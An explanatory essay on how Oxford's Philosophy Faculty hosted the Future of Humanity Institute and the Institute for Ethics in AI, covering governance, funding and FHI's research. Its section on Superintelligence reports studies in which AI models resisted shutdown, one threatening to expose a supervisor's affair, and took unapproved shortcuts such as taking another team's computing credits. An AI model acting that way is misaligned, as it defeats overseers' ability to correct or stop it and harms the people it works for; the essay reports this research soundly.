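# Oxford's Philosophy Faculty as Host to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Institute for Ethics in AI

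## How do institutes fit into Oxford's faculties?

The University of Oxford placed two research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Institute for Ethics in AI, in its Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. The Institute for Ethics in AI began with a 2019 gift to the university from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman. It is still running, and its researchers study the moral problems that AI raises.

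Both institutes have been part of the Philosophy Faculty rather than separate departments. The Institute for Ethics in AI describes itself this way on its website, and the Future of Humanity Institute called the faculty its "organizational home" in its closing statement. Oxford's research repository lists the Future of Humanity Institute's final report (2024) under the Humanities Division and the Philosophy Faculty, and lists the institute only as its publisher.

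One claim about both institutes is that being in the philosophy faculty led them to favour abstract, long-range and moral questions over research that would help governments or companies make decisions. Judging this claim requires knowing what an Oxford faculty can do to an institute within it and who makes the faculty's decisions.

The university publishes its rules, but the faculty has said little in public about how it applied them to FHI, and most accounts come from FHI's own people. The fullest is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), by Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, who calls it an epitaph and warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". The journalist Tom Ough wrote from outside the institute, but his *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also starts from the institute's closing statement and its complaint of "increasing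 administrative headwinds".

| | Future of Humanity Institute | Institute for Ethics in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2005 to 16 April 2024 | From the 2019 gift to the present |
| Founder or first director | Nick Bostrom, founder and director | John Tasioulas, first director |
| Main funder | Oxford Martin School at first, later the grant-maker Open Philanthropy | Stephen Schwarzman |
| Present status | Closed | Running, within the Faculty of Philosophy |

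### The layers of the university

Oxford is a federation. It has 36 colleges, three societies that work much like colleges, and four small halls of religious foundation, according to the University of Oxford's *How we are run*. Each college governs itself, chooses and houses its own undergraduates, and teaches them in tutorials. The university sets the courses, organises lectures, examines students and awards degrees. Both institutes belong to the part of Oxford outside the colleges, which staff call the "central University", a term defined in the University of Oxford's *Organisational structure*.

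Congregation is the highest body in the central University, and the University of Oxford's *Governance and finance* compares it to a parliament. It has just over 5,000 members, including academics, college heads and senior research and administrative staff. Council, a much smaller body, sets the university's policy and strategy and is responsible for its administration and finances. The four academic divisions below Council are Humanities; Social Sciences; Medical Sciences; and Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences. Each has a full-time head and a board. Philosophy is one of the nine faculties in the Humanities Division.

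The split of responsibilities that matters most to an institute is between the division and the faculty. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002* (2002), a divisional board oversees budgets, space, staffing and fundraising across its faculties. It also draws up five-year plans, manages relations with outside funders and approves the academic appointments that the faculties make. The same regulations give the faculties "day-to-day operational responsibility" for budgets, space and staffing. An institute that wants to hire someone or spend money therefore deals with the faculty first, and the division mainly provides a second approval.

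When a divisional board makes its plans, it must bear in mind "the particular needs of small units and interdisciplinary activities". This duty does not give an institute the power to insist on anything.

Institutes also have no seat on the Humanities Board, which runs the division. The board consists of the head of the division, the chairs of the nine faculty boards, the head of the Ruskin School of Art, a second representative from most of the faculties, and two people whom the colleges appoint. Philosophy has two places, for its chair and vice-chair. The Medical Sciences Board reserves a seat for externally funded research staff and another for a member of its research staff forum, and the Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Board also has a place for a researcher. The Humanities Board has no such seat, although it may co-opt up to four extra members. These are the regulations as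 they stood after October 2025. Council has amended them dozens of times since 2002, so the membership may have differed in some of FHI's years.

The Oxford Martin School, originally called the James Martin 21st Century School, funds research teams in many departments. It gave FHI its first money, while the Faculty of Philosophy remained the employer. Sandberg recalls that under its director Ian Goldin, the School pressed its institutes on the "so what?" question, meaning how their research could change the world, and paid for policy outreach where they had an answer. FHI's early funder therefore encouraged it to work on policy, whatever the Faculty may have preferred.

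### What a faculty controls

When an institute has a grant to appoint a researcher, the faculty convenes the appointment panel, which includes academics from outside the institute. Sandberg writes that this narrowed the choice in FHI's first years, because the outside members had to be able to follow a candidate's work. Senior appointments were harder still, and he reports that they were "nearly impossible to arrange" when the candidate's home discipline belonged to another faculty. He blames a rigid administrative structure but cites no written rule, so his account doesn't show whether the obstacle was a regulation, a habit or a series of separate refusals. The obstacle still bears directly on the claim about philosophy, because an institute that struggles to hire senior economists or computer scientists will lean towards questions that philosophers can answer.

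Pay is less negotiable. A faculty can propose where an associate professor should sit within the university's pay scale, and the divisional board considers the proposal. Administrative posts also have salary bands. The University of Oxford's *Institute Manager* (2025), an advertisement for someone to run the Institute for Ethics in AI, listed a salary of £56,623 to £65,336, a range of less than £9,000.

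Before an institute can spend a grant, the university has to approve it and the faculty has to make the money available in an account the institute can draw on. Sandberg says that after both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account within the faculty. One of FHI's administrators jokingly defined a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. The story concerns a single grant and comes from the aggrieved party, so it cannot show what was normal, but it does show that an approved grant could be delayed before it reached the institute's account.

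An institute without laboratories spends most of its money on people, so whoever controls hiring also controls spending. FHI's largest grant, £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018, was by Sandberg's account the biggest donation in the faculty's history at the time. A large part of it was never spent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and to the hiring freeze that followed. According to FHI's closing statement, the freeze, which the faculty imposed from 2020, also covered fundraising.

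An institute's public presence also depends to some degree on its host. FHI's website was at a university address, and Sandberg notes that the institute lost the ability to update it in 2022. He does not explain who withdrew the access or why, so the loss cannot be attributed to the faculty with confidence on his account alone.

### Permanent posts and grant posts

Two people who do similar research in the same building may have very different standing in the faculty. The usual permanent post is the associate professorship. After an initial period of review, its holder normally keeps it until retirement. Associate professors teach the faculty's students and sit on its committees. Many of these posts are joint appointments with a college. When the University of Oxford (2019) advertised one in philosophy with St John's College, it directed enquiries to either the chair of the Philosophy Faculty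 Board or a college officer. The duties included undergraduate admissions and a share of the college's administration.

A fixed-term research post lasts as long as a grant pays for it. At FHI that usually meant two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that the institute offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. The short contracts were partly FHI's own choice. Sandberg writes that dismissing anyone at Oxford was "basically impossible", so the institute could risk hiring an unusual candidate only on a contract that would expire. Administrative posts can also be fixed-term, such as the manager's job at the Institute for Ethics in AI, which runs to 30 September 2029.

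This flexibility came with less influence in the faculty. Members of the Faculty of Philosophy elect seven of their own to the Faculty Board for two-year terms. Under the University of Oxford's *Elections to Faculty Boards* (2024), only members of the faculty may nominate candidates, stand or vote. The 2024 notice lists three candidates for four vacancies. All three were professors with college fellowships, and as far as the list shows, all their nominators were also professors with colleges.

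Formally, voting rights depend on faculty membership rather than a permanent post, so a grant-funded researcher who was a member could vote and stand for election. But a contract of two or three years barely covers one term on the board and leaves little time to become known to the colleagues who vote. Permanent academics are in a position to run the faculty year after year. At its peak FHI had around 40 staff, a large group for a humanities faculty to host, but their number alone gave them no say in how the faculty treated them. Some senior staff may have had a vote in Congregation, which admits senior research staff, but none in the faculty that employed them.

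### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a catastrophe that left survivors with no prospect of recovery would also count. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. People who hold this view are often concerned about existential risk, but neither position requires the other. Someone who cares only about people now alive still has good reason to prevent a war that would kill them all, and a longtermist may want to improve a future that is not at risk of being cut short.

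AI ethics is the study of what people ought to do in building and using artificial intelligence. The Institute for Ethics in AI interprets the field broadly, to include the social effects of systems already in use, the problem of building AI that reflects human values, and what it calls fundamental questions about machines and humanity. AI governance is the study of the laws, institutions and norms that steer how people develop and use AI. Sandberg explains that FHI was interested in governance because even if engineers found out how to make AI safe, someone would still have to ensure that developers used the method.

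### Sorting research by kind and horizon

"Abstract" and "policy-relevant" are too loose to test a claim with. Two separate labels for each piece of research do better, one for the kind of question and one for the horizon. There are four kinds:

- A normative question is about what people ought to do or value.
- A conceptual or formal question is about what an idea means, or what follows from stated assumptions. Researchers answer it by analysis, proof or a mathematical model.
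- An empirical question is about what is the case, and the answer rests on data, surveys, experiments, cases or documents.
- A policy design question is about which rule, institution or procedure would achieve a given aim.

The horizon is either present systems or the far future. Present systems include anything that was in use when the researcher wrote, or that engineers could then have built by known methods. For work outside AI, the label also covers current events such as an epidemic. The far future covers abilities that nobody yet knew how to build and effects that play out over many generations. Which label applies depends on when the work was written, because a machine that was speculative in 2005 may be on sale twenty years later.

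A list of topics is a poor guide to the kind of research an institute does, because one topic can raise several kinds of question. In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a diagnostic program whose verdicts its doctors cannot explain to their patients. Whether the hospital may rely on the program is a normative question about present systems. Whether patients ignore advice more often when it comes without an explanation is an empirical question, which a researcher could test in a trial. Whether a statement of the program's error rate counts as an explanation is a conceptual question, and what a regulator should make hospitals disclose is a question of policy design.

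A second invented question, at the other end of the scale, is how inspectors could verify a treaty in which every state promises not to build a machine more capable than all of humanity. That is policy design for the far future. If a historian studied the question through the records of nuclear inspections, and her main finding was about which inspections caught cheating, the work would be empirical because that finding is about what happened. Its horizon would still be the far future, because the finding is meant to help verify such a treaty. A paper that mixes several kinds of work is labelled according to the question its main result answers.

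Empirical policy work, which being housed in a philosophy faculty supposedly crowded out, is research that uses data, surveys, cases or documents to inform a decision by a government, company or other body. The historian's study would qualify despite its remote subject, but a treaty drafted from first principles would not, even if its purpose were practical. The claim about philosophy therefore contains at least two claims, one about the kind of question an institute studies and one about its time horizon, and the evidence could support either without the other. For example, an institute that worked only on hospital ethics would be entirely normative but do no long-range work.

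## Why did the Future of Humanity Institute start in philosophy?

Nick Bostrom already had a post in the Faculty of Philosophy when money for an institute became available. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics, a lectureship at Yale until 2002, and a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship in the Oxford faculty from 2003 to 2005. Ough seems to place him in Oxford a year or two earlier, but Bostrom's dates agree with those in the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study from the philosophy part of its submission to Britain's national assessment of research. Bostrom had also studied physics, computational neuroscience and artificial intelligence, so the philosophy post matched only part of his training.

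The money came from James Martin, who had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s, worked for IBM, and made a fortune from seminars, textbooks and videos about computing. In The Independent's *The $100 man* (2011), he described giving a lecture in Hong Kong on the morning after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He had rewritten the talk overnight, and when he pressed the stunned audience for questions, someone asked about an IBM operating system. He said the experience led him to turn from the computer industry to the survival of humanity.

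In June 2005 he gave Oxford $100 million for a school that would study the century's problems across disciplines. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) put the gift at £60 million, while Ough puts it at over £70 million. FHI's share was small by either figure.

### Record and lore

How Bostrom reached Martin is less certain. By Ough's account, the two men had met sometime in the early 2000s. Bostrom then learned of Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, the use of medicine or technology to raise people's abilities above the normal range. Bostrom took his case to the university's development office, which handles donations. The story goes that he was seated next to Martin at a dinner for Oxford's biggest donors and won him over. Ough calls the dinner "FHI lore" and warns that the details are hazy after twenty years.

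The fellowship, the gift and the length of the first grant are all documented. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reported in *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems* that nearly all the new school's institutes had funding for three years, based on project outlines with defined objectives. That matches the phrase "initially for a 3-year period" in the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement. The accounts of Savulescu's part and the approach to the development office rest on recollection, probably Bostrom's own. The evidence for the dinner is weaker still, but the rest of the story doesn't depend on it.

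Martin's continuing interest is better documented. He produced a documentary in 2006 in which Bostrom appeared, and Sandberg remembers him arguing for the Future of Humanity Institute whenever he visited Oxford. When Martin died in 2013, the institute wrote that it owed its establishment and much of its later success to him.

The most likely reason the institute went into philosophy rather than, say, computer science is practical. Martin's school had no central building, and a university press officer described it to Physics Today as "a virtual school in a way". Its research teams stayed in departments across Oxford, so a new institute needed a department to host it, and its director, Bostrom, already belonged to the philosophy faculty. Ough credits that membership with bringing Bostrom the opportunity, but doesn't describe anyone weighing philosophy against the alternatives.

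Martin, the donor, had his own reasons for wanting philosophers involved. He told The Independent that he had also talked to Harvard, Yale and Stanford, and had concluded that an American university would have let the project become one about technology. He thought that scientists and philosophers at Oxford talked to each other. He also expected results, and the newspaper described the school's overriding condition as "direct, practical bearing" on the century's problems.

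FHI also had a neighbour in philosophy with related interests. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded in 2003, studied moral questions in medicine and public life, and the two groups shared offices in Littlegate House, alongside other small university centres. Sandberg writes that FHI "incubated inside and alongside the Centre". FHI's topics were more futuristic, but both groups accepted that practical ethics could cover global policy and the interests of future generations as well as decisions about individual patients.

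In the founding notice on Bostrom's website, the Future of Humanity Institute presented itself as part of Martin's school and did not mention the Philosophy Faculty at all. Only later, on the website for its 2008 conference on global catastrophes, did the Future of Humanity Institute describe itself as part of both. The notice announced four programmes:

- global catastrophic risks;
- ways of "maximizing human potential";
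- the ethics and public perception of human enhancement;
- the impact of future technologies, including artificial intelligence.

This plan bears on the claim that being based in the philosophy faculty pushed FHI towards remote and abstract questions, because the plan already took a long view before the faculty began managing the institute. Bostrom had been writing about existential risk since at least 2001. The plan also included empirical questions, such as how people in different cultures judge possible changes to the human condition and what biases affect their judgement. If the faculty narrowed FHI's work, it did so later, through hiring and the kinds of paper it valued.

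### The lean years

Sandberg counts three salaried researchers, besides the director, under the first grant. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a chronology built largely from archived web pages, names four research fellows who had joined by the end of 2006, so Sandberg's count may cover only part of the period. One of the four was Sandberg, who came in January. The other three had jobs that a philosophy department might have advertised anyway: Rebecca Roache worked on the ethics of enhancement and new technology, Nicholas Shackel on theoretical ethics, and Rafaela Hillerbrand on ethical and epistemological problems in decisions under uncertainty.

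Sandberg attributes some of this to the outside members of the appointment panels, but his own case suggests that people from other fields could pass them. Ough describes Sandberg's interview, in which he explained some neuroscience to the faculty staff assessing him, mentioned that he could design websites, and was hired. The panels favoured candidates who could explain themselves to philosophers. That is a looser requirement than a philosophy degree, though it would still have worked against someone whose research took a page of equations to state.

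The same pressure affected what people wrote once they had the job. Sandberg recalls that in these years members of FHI "felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible", meaning recognisable to scholars in an established field as contributions to it. They sometimes took up less relevant topics to bring in funding and to fit in with the academics around them. The pressure to bring in funding could have arisen anywhere in the university, so only the pressure to fit in has much to do with the host faculty.

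FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. FHI and the Uehiro Centre together formed its Oxford branch, which worked on cognitive enhancement, such as the use of drugs to improve memory or attention. The funder expected agreed outputs, or "deliverables", and Sandberg says FHI aimed to supply them while protecting space for the questions it cared about more.

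The subject of ENHANCE was familiar to FHI, since two of the institute's four founding programmes concerned enhancement. It also attracted academic interest. According to Rice, a paper on cognitive enhancement that Bostrom and Sandberg published in 2009 was FHI's most cited article by 2011. Despite this interest, FHI was winding the work down by about 2010, because its researchers had come to think that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI.

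From November 2005 to July 2007, by the institute's own count, its members produced:

- 40 journal papers, with 32 more in preparation;
- 43 articles and book chapters;
- 5 books;
- 20 reprints and translations.

Forty papers in 21 months is a remarkable rate for a director and three or four researchers. Much of the work came from the director, Bostrom, who lists 17 journal papers dated 2005 to 2007, although some of them appeared before the period began. It is also unclear from the count how much of the work served FHI's purpose. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount may have been done to satisfy grants, and that the spread of topics caused some concern about a lack of focus.

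He reproduces a reply to that concern from the web forum LessWrong, written from the institute's side. According to the reply, without unrestricted money FHI had to "chase academic funding pots", which forced it into less relevant work. Private donors might then decide not to give because of that work. A small institute could remain in this position for a long time, because it had no money to do the research that would persuade donors to fund it.

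### Paid work for an insurer

FHI also raised money from the insurance industry to pay researchers. In 2010 Bostrom advised the modelling division of Amlin, a London reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). According to the University of Oxford, the advice so impressed Amlin that it put £900,000 towards a joint project. The Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced the collaboration that May. FHI said at the time that the money would cover three full-time researchers and a project leader under Bostrom for three years. This was about as many researchers as FHI had employed in its first years.

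Amlin had good reason to ask whether shared models could produce a collapse like the financial crisis of 2007–8. Insurers who cover hurricanes or earthquakes use computer models of catastrophes because the worst events are too rare for them to rely on past claims. Much of the industry uses the same few models. One firm's private mistake about hurricane losses hurts that firm, but the same mistake in a shared model leaves many firms with too little money set aside for the same storm. Before the storm, every firm can look prudent by the standards of its competitors. The reinsurers they turn to for help afterward may have made the same error.

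Many of the speakers at the project's first conference, in February 2014, came from outside philosophy. The Oxford Martin School (2014) listed experts in ecology, complex systems, catastrophe modelling, psychology and economics. In November 2015, a working party of 30 academics and practitioners published the project's main product, a white paper on the risks of modelling in insurance. The working party included insurers, brokers, regulators and model vendors, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). The paper came with guidelines and a scorecard for measuring systemic risk. Its diagnosis was that insurance decision-makers relied too heavily on models, according to Amlin's *(Re)insurance Decision-Makers Are Over-reliant, on “Autopilot,” Overly Trusting of Models* (2015).

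By the labels set out earlier, most of this was policy design for present systems, with some empirical study of how people in the industry make decisions. FHI did this work inside the faculty for three years, although a philosophy home supposedly discouraged it. Sandberg believes it was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford philosophy. The doubts he reports came from FHI. He calls the research useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to a collaboration with the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford.

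Ough treats the insurance research as an obligation that came with Amlin's money, though he adds that Sandberg found it fascinating. He places it in FHI's "early days", which is misleading, since the project began in the institute's eighth year. FHI was still taking applied contracts outside its main concerns when Bostrom was finishing *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI.

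The philosophers were glad to use the result. The University of Oxford reported Amlin's £900,000 in a case study meant to show that philosophy had influence outside universities. The case study rested almost entirely on Bostrom's work, and Oxford also cited his advice to the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and to a forum of the US State Department. Universities write such documents to win credit, so this one is poor evidence of what Bostrom's colleagues thought of him. But it does show that in about 2013 FHI's contacts with business and government were useful to the faculty in reports of this kind.

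### What the money allowed

The fullest list of FHI's income is in Sandberg's report. The figures below are his, in the currencies in which he gives them.

| Source | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | £1.3m | 2006–2012 | Founding and early research |
| Oxford Martin School, Future of Technology programme | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | Long-range technological change |
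| Private donor to the same programme | £225,000 | 2012–2014 | Supplement |
| Amlin | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals | £760,000 | Before 2016 | Donations |
| Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology | $1.8m | 2015 | Grants to FHI researchers |
| European Research Council | €2m | 2015 | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 | General support |
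| Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | 2018 | Expansion, mainly in AI and biosecurity |

The Oxford Martin School has given two dates for when it stopped funding the institute. Its page *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, while its announcement of the Open Philanthropy grant gives 2015 (Oxford Martin School, 2018). The earlier date fits the end of the first grant, and the later one probably includes the technology programme.

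Sandberg divides FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The amounts behind those shares add up to £4.16 million, or £4.39 million if the £225,000 was separate from the £760,000, so the 2018 grant was 3.0 to 3.2 times as large. But Sandberg's breakdown omits European money and the Future of Life Institute's grants. Adding the two 2015 awards at roughly that year's exchange rates brings the total for FHI's first eleven years to nearly £7 million, and the 2018 grant promised about twice that.

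The grant is called "promised" because the Oxford Martin School described it as "up to" £13.3 million, with £6 million committed at the start. The EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* put Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI at over $20 million by July 2022, which is close to the sum of the two grants in the table. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good and was partly founded by Oxford philosophers.

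Sandberg calls the new money "generous and unrestricted" and says it left FHI free to expand wherever its researchers thought they could make the most difference. They could now set up their own groups with wide autonomy, including one on biological risks. In 2018 FHI also began to train people. Its Research Scholars Programme gave promising young researchers two years at the institute without confining them to a narrow topic, and its doctoral scholarships went to Oxford students in subjects as varied as law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. It would have been awkward to fund any of this with an academic grant for a defined project. According to Ough, the pressure to publish in conventional journals also eased.

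FHI turned to AI before this money arrived. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* grew out of a chapter he began in 2009, and FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when the Martin School was still its main funder. Sandberg places the large increase in funding after the book's success. FHI's AI research attracted the money, which then let FHI do much more of that research and drop the work it had taken on to pay salaries.

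"Unrestricted" is also only partly accurate. Open Philanthropy did not ask for a scorecard or deliverables, but it specified purposes for the 2018 grant, including the scholars programme until 2021 and funding for up to eight graduate students. The funds beyond the first £6 million were for recruiting staff, and the faculty still ran the appointments.

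## What did the Future of Humanity Institute study?

In FHI's first progress report, from April 2006, Bostrom described an "opportunistic research agenda", in which the institute would choose questions that it could make progress on and whose answers would most help humanity steer its future. Almost any subject could qualify. Sandberg's survey of the results covers the dangers of particle accelerators, drugs that strengthen romantic attachment, the apparent absence of aliens and the control of advanced AI. He chose which projects to describe, but readers can judge the arguments in the papers for themselves.

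The institute later gave the name macrostrategy to what connected these subjects, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes. Much of it was a search for "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that would overturn a person's priorities. Sandberg compares finding one to realising you have been holding the map upside down.

### Astronomical waste

The model for this kind of argument is older than FHI. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. Stars are burning and nobody is using their energy, so he estimated how many lives that energy could support:

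1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced technology, a computer around one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so one star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸.
4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second.

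For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, Bostrom offers a second estimate that assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second. His argument depends only on the numbers being huge, so he doesn't insist on either one.

Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who think we ought to bring about the greatest total well-being, should follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" rather than put speeding up technology first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last only years or decades. Suppose that the future will last a billion years, with each year worth the same. Raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point is then worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of that length in exchange for one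 percentage point less existential risk.

The argument assumes that the extra lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that well-being does not count for much less because it comes later. Bostrom argues that the last two assumptions can be weakened a good deal. He also considers the opposing view that we owe something only to people who exist or will exist anyway, so a life that never begins is no loss. On that view, extinction is bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from the lives of each of the six billion people then alive, a terrible disaster but one comparable to world poverty or disease.

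He then argues that if there is even a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy the settlement of space, perhaps through advances in medicine, they too have an enormous amount to gain. But they have to live long enough to benefit, so someone with this moral view must weigh speed against safety, and the rule that safety always comes first holds only for those who count the interests of possible people.

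According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, later writers usually use the phrase to mean the loss from never expanding into space, whereas Bostrom's title refers to the loss from expanding late.

Under the labels set out earlier, the paper is normative work on the far future, which is the kind of work a philosophy faculty supposedly encourages. Its form is conventional, and *Utilitas*, a journal of moral philosophy, published it two years before FHI opened.

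### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces a problem that can arise even when everyone means well. In its opening example, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas circulated a version of the paper in 2013 as a working paper titled *The Unilateralist’s Curse*.

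In the unilateralist's curse model, any one of several agents can take an action that would affect everyone. Each agent estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good. Each agent then refrains with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N agents refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one acts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

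If five agents each have a 10% chance of error, the probability that all five refrain is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that someone acts. That chance rises to 65% with ten agents and 88% with twenty, even though each agent is no more likely to err. The group's behaviour depends on its most optimistic member, and a larger group is likely to have a more optimistic one. The same thing happens in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate wins and that estimate is usually too high.

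The risk depends heavily on how independent the agents' judgments are. If all five rely on the same mistaken report, they will be wrong together, and the risk stays at 10%. Real groups usually fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this. The agents can share their evidence and try to agree. If they cannot communicate, each can judge the action on the assumption that everyone else has rejected it, and set a higher bar for acting. Or they can keep their opinions but leave the decision to a law, a custom or a vote.

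In the example, a majority vote cuts the risk of the harmful action from 41% to under 1%, because three of the five agents would have to make the same mistake. A majority can also block a good idea that one agent would have carried out alone, but if each agent has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good idea, this too happens less than 1% of the time.

The obvious objections come from history, because people now admire many of those who acted alone. The paper's example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the paper's admission that the principle might not have improved matters in the past. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that a bias towards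 acting alone could have been useful in ages when most scholars deferred too much to authority. The second reply is sound, but it concedes a lot, because the mathematics describes one pressure on a group, and only evidence about a particular field can establish whether people in it act alone too often or too rarely. The paper gives examples, such as the grazier who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, but does not measure this for any field.

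The paper's main result is formal, but most of its cases concern present technology rather than the far future. One example is gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population.

### Superintelligence and its two theses

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could be very hard to control. Much of the argument depends on two theses he had published in a 2012 paper.

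The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. Its intelligence would make it better at calculating them but would not lead it to care about anything else.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to acquire more computers. This suggests that even a harmless-sounding goal could lead to dangerous behaviour, and under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals in the first place.

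Experiments bear differently on the two theses. Orthogonality concerns what is possible, so a few well-behaved AI systems do not refute it. Refuting it would require a reason why high intelligence must produce good goals. Instrumental convergence comes closer to a prediction, though the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that it needs further premises before it predicts a catastrophe. If an agent has several goals and one of them is to respect what people want, staying switched on may serve some of its goals but frustrate that one. An existential catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals an agent might have. To conclude that a machine would resist shutdown even when its actions were leading to disaster, one has to assume something about its goals and how it ranks them.

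In 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which it gave its model Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Thorstad looks more closely at another study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

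These results depended heavily on the wording. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to keep asking for problems, and the resistance disappeared. Much of what looked like self-preservation may have been confusion about which instruction took priority. In April 2026, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* proposed a different way to tell the two apart, by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions.

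Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed the test in *Instrumental Choices* to reduce such confusion. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of money for cloud computing. The model can apply for more or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers ran each task three times per model under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

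The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. Three comparisons help to explain why it happened:

- When the approved procedure could not succeed, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210.
- When the rules allowed the shortcut but it was of no use, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower than when it was both allowed and useful.
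- Telling the model that the task was critical made no difference.

The first two results are what one would expect if models choose the shortcut because it helps them finish, which supports a modest form of Bostrom's idea. This doesn't establish that agents with many different final goals would converge on the same behaviour, since every goal in the test was a task assigned by a user. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also say that the behaviour does not confirm the thesis, and they found no sign of coherent planning against users. But the low rates are not a reason to dismiss the thesis, because the tasks were short and none involved several agents working together or a memory that lasted from one job to the next.

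FHI also employed Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology and a prominent critic of Bostrom's view. He argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from a collection of specialised services rather than from a single agent with its own goals. Sandberg thinks this anticipated much of what followed. The evidence is more mixed now that developers give the same language models tools and let them carry out long tasks, which is why researchers test them for shortcuts.

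### Estimating rare disasters

FHI's work on extinction included a 2019 paper in which Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used data on how long humans have survived to estimate the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, so even that figure looks rather high.

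Any species that studies its own past will find that it has survived so far, which can bias an estimate of its extinction risk. Bostrom had worked on this kind of bias, called an observation selection effect, before FHI opened, and the three authors accounted for it. The result matters to FHI's wider argument because most researchers there thought the risk from human technology was far above this natural rate. By the earlier labels, the paper is empirical work with a far-future purpose.

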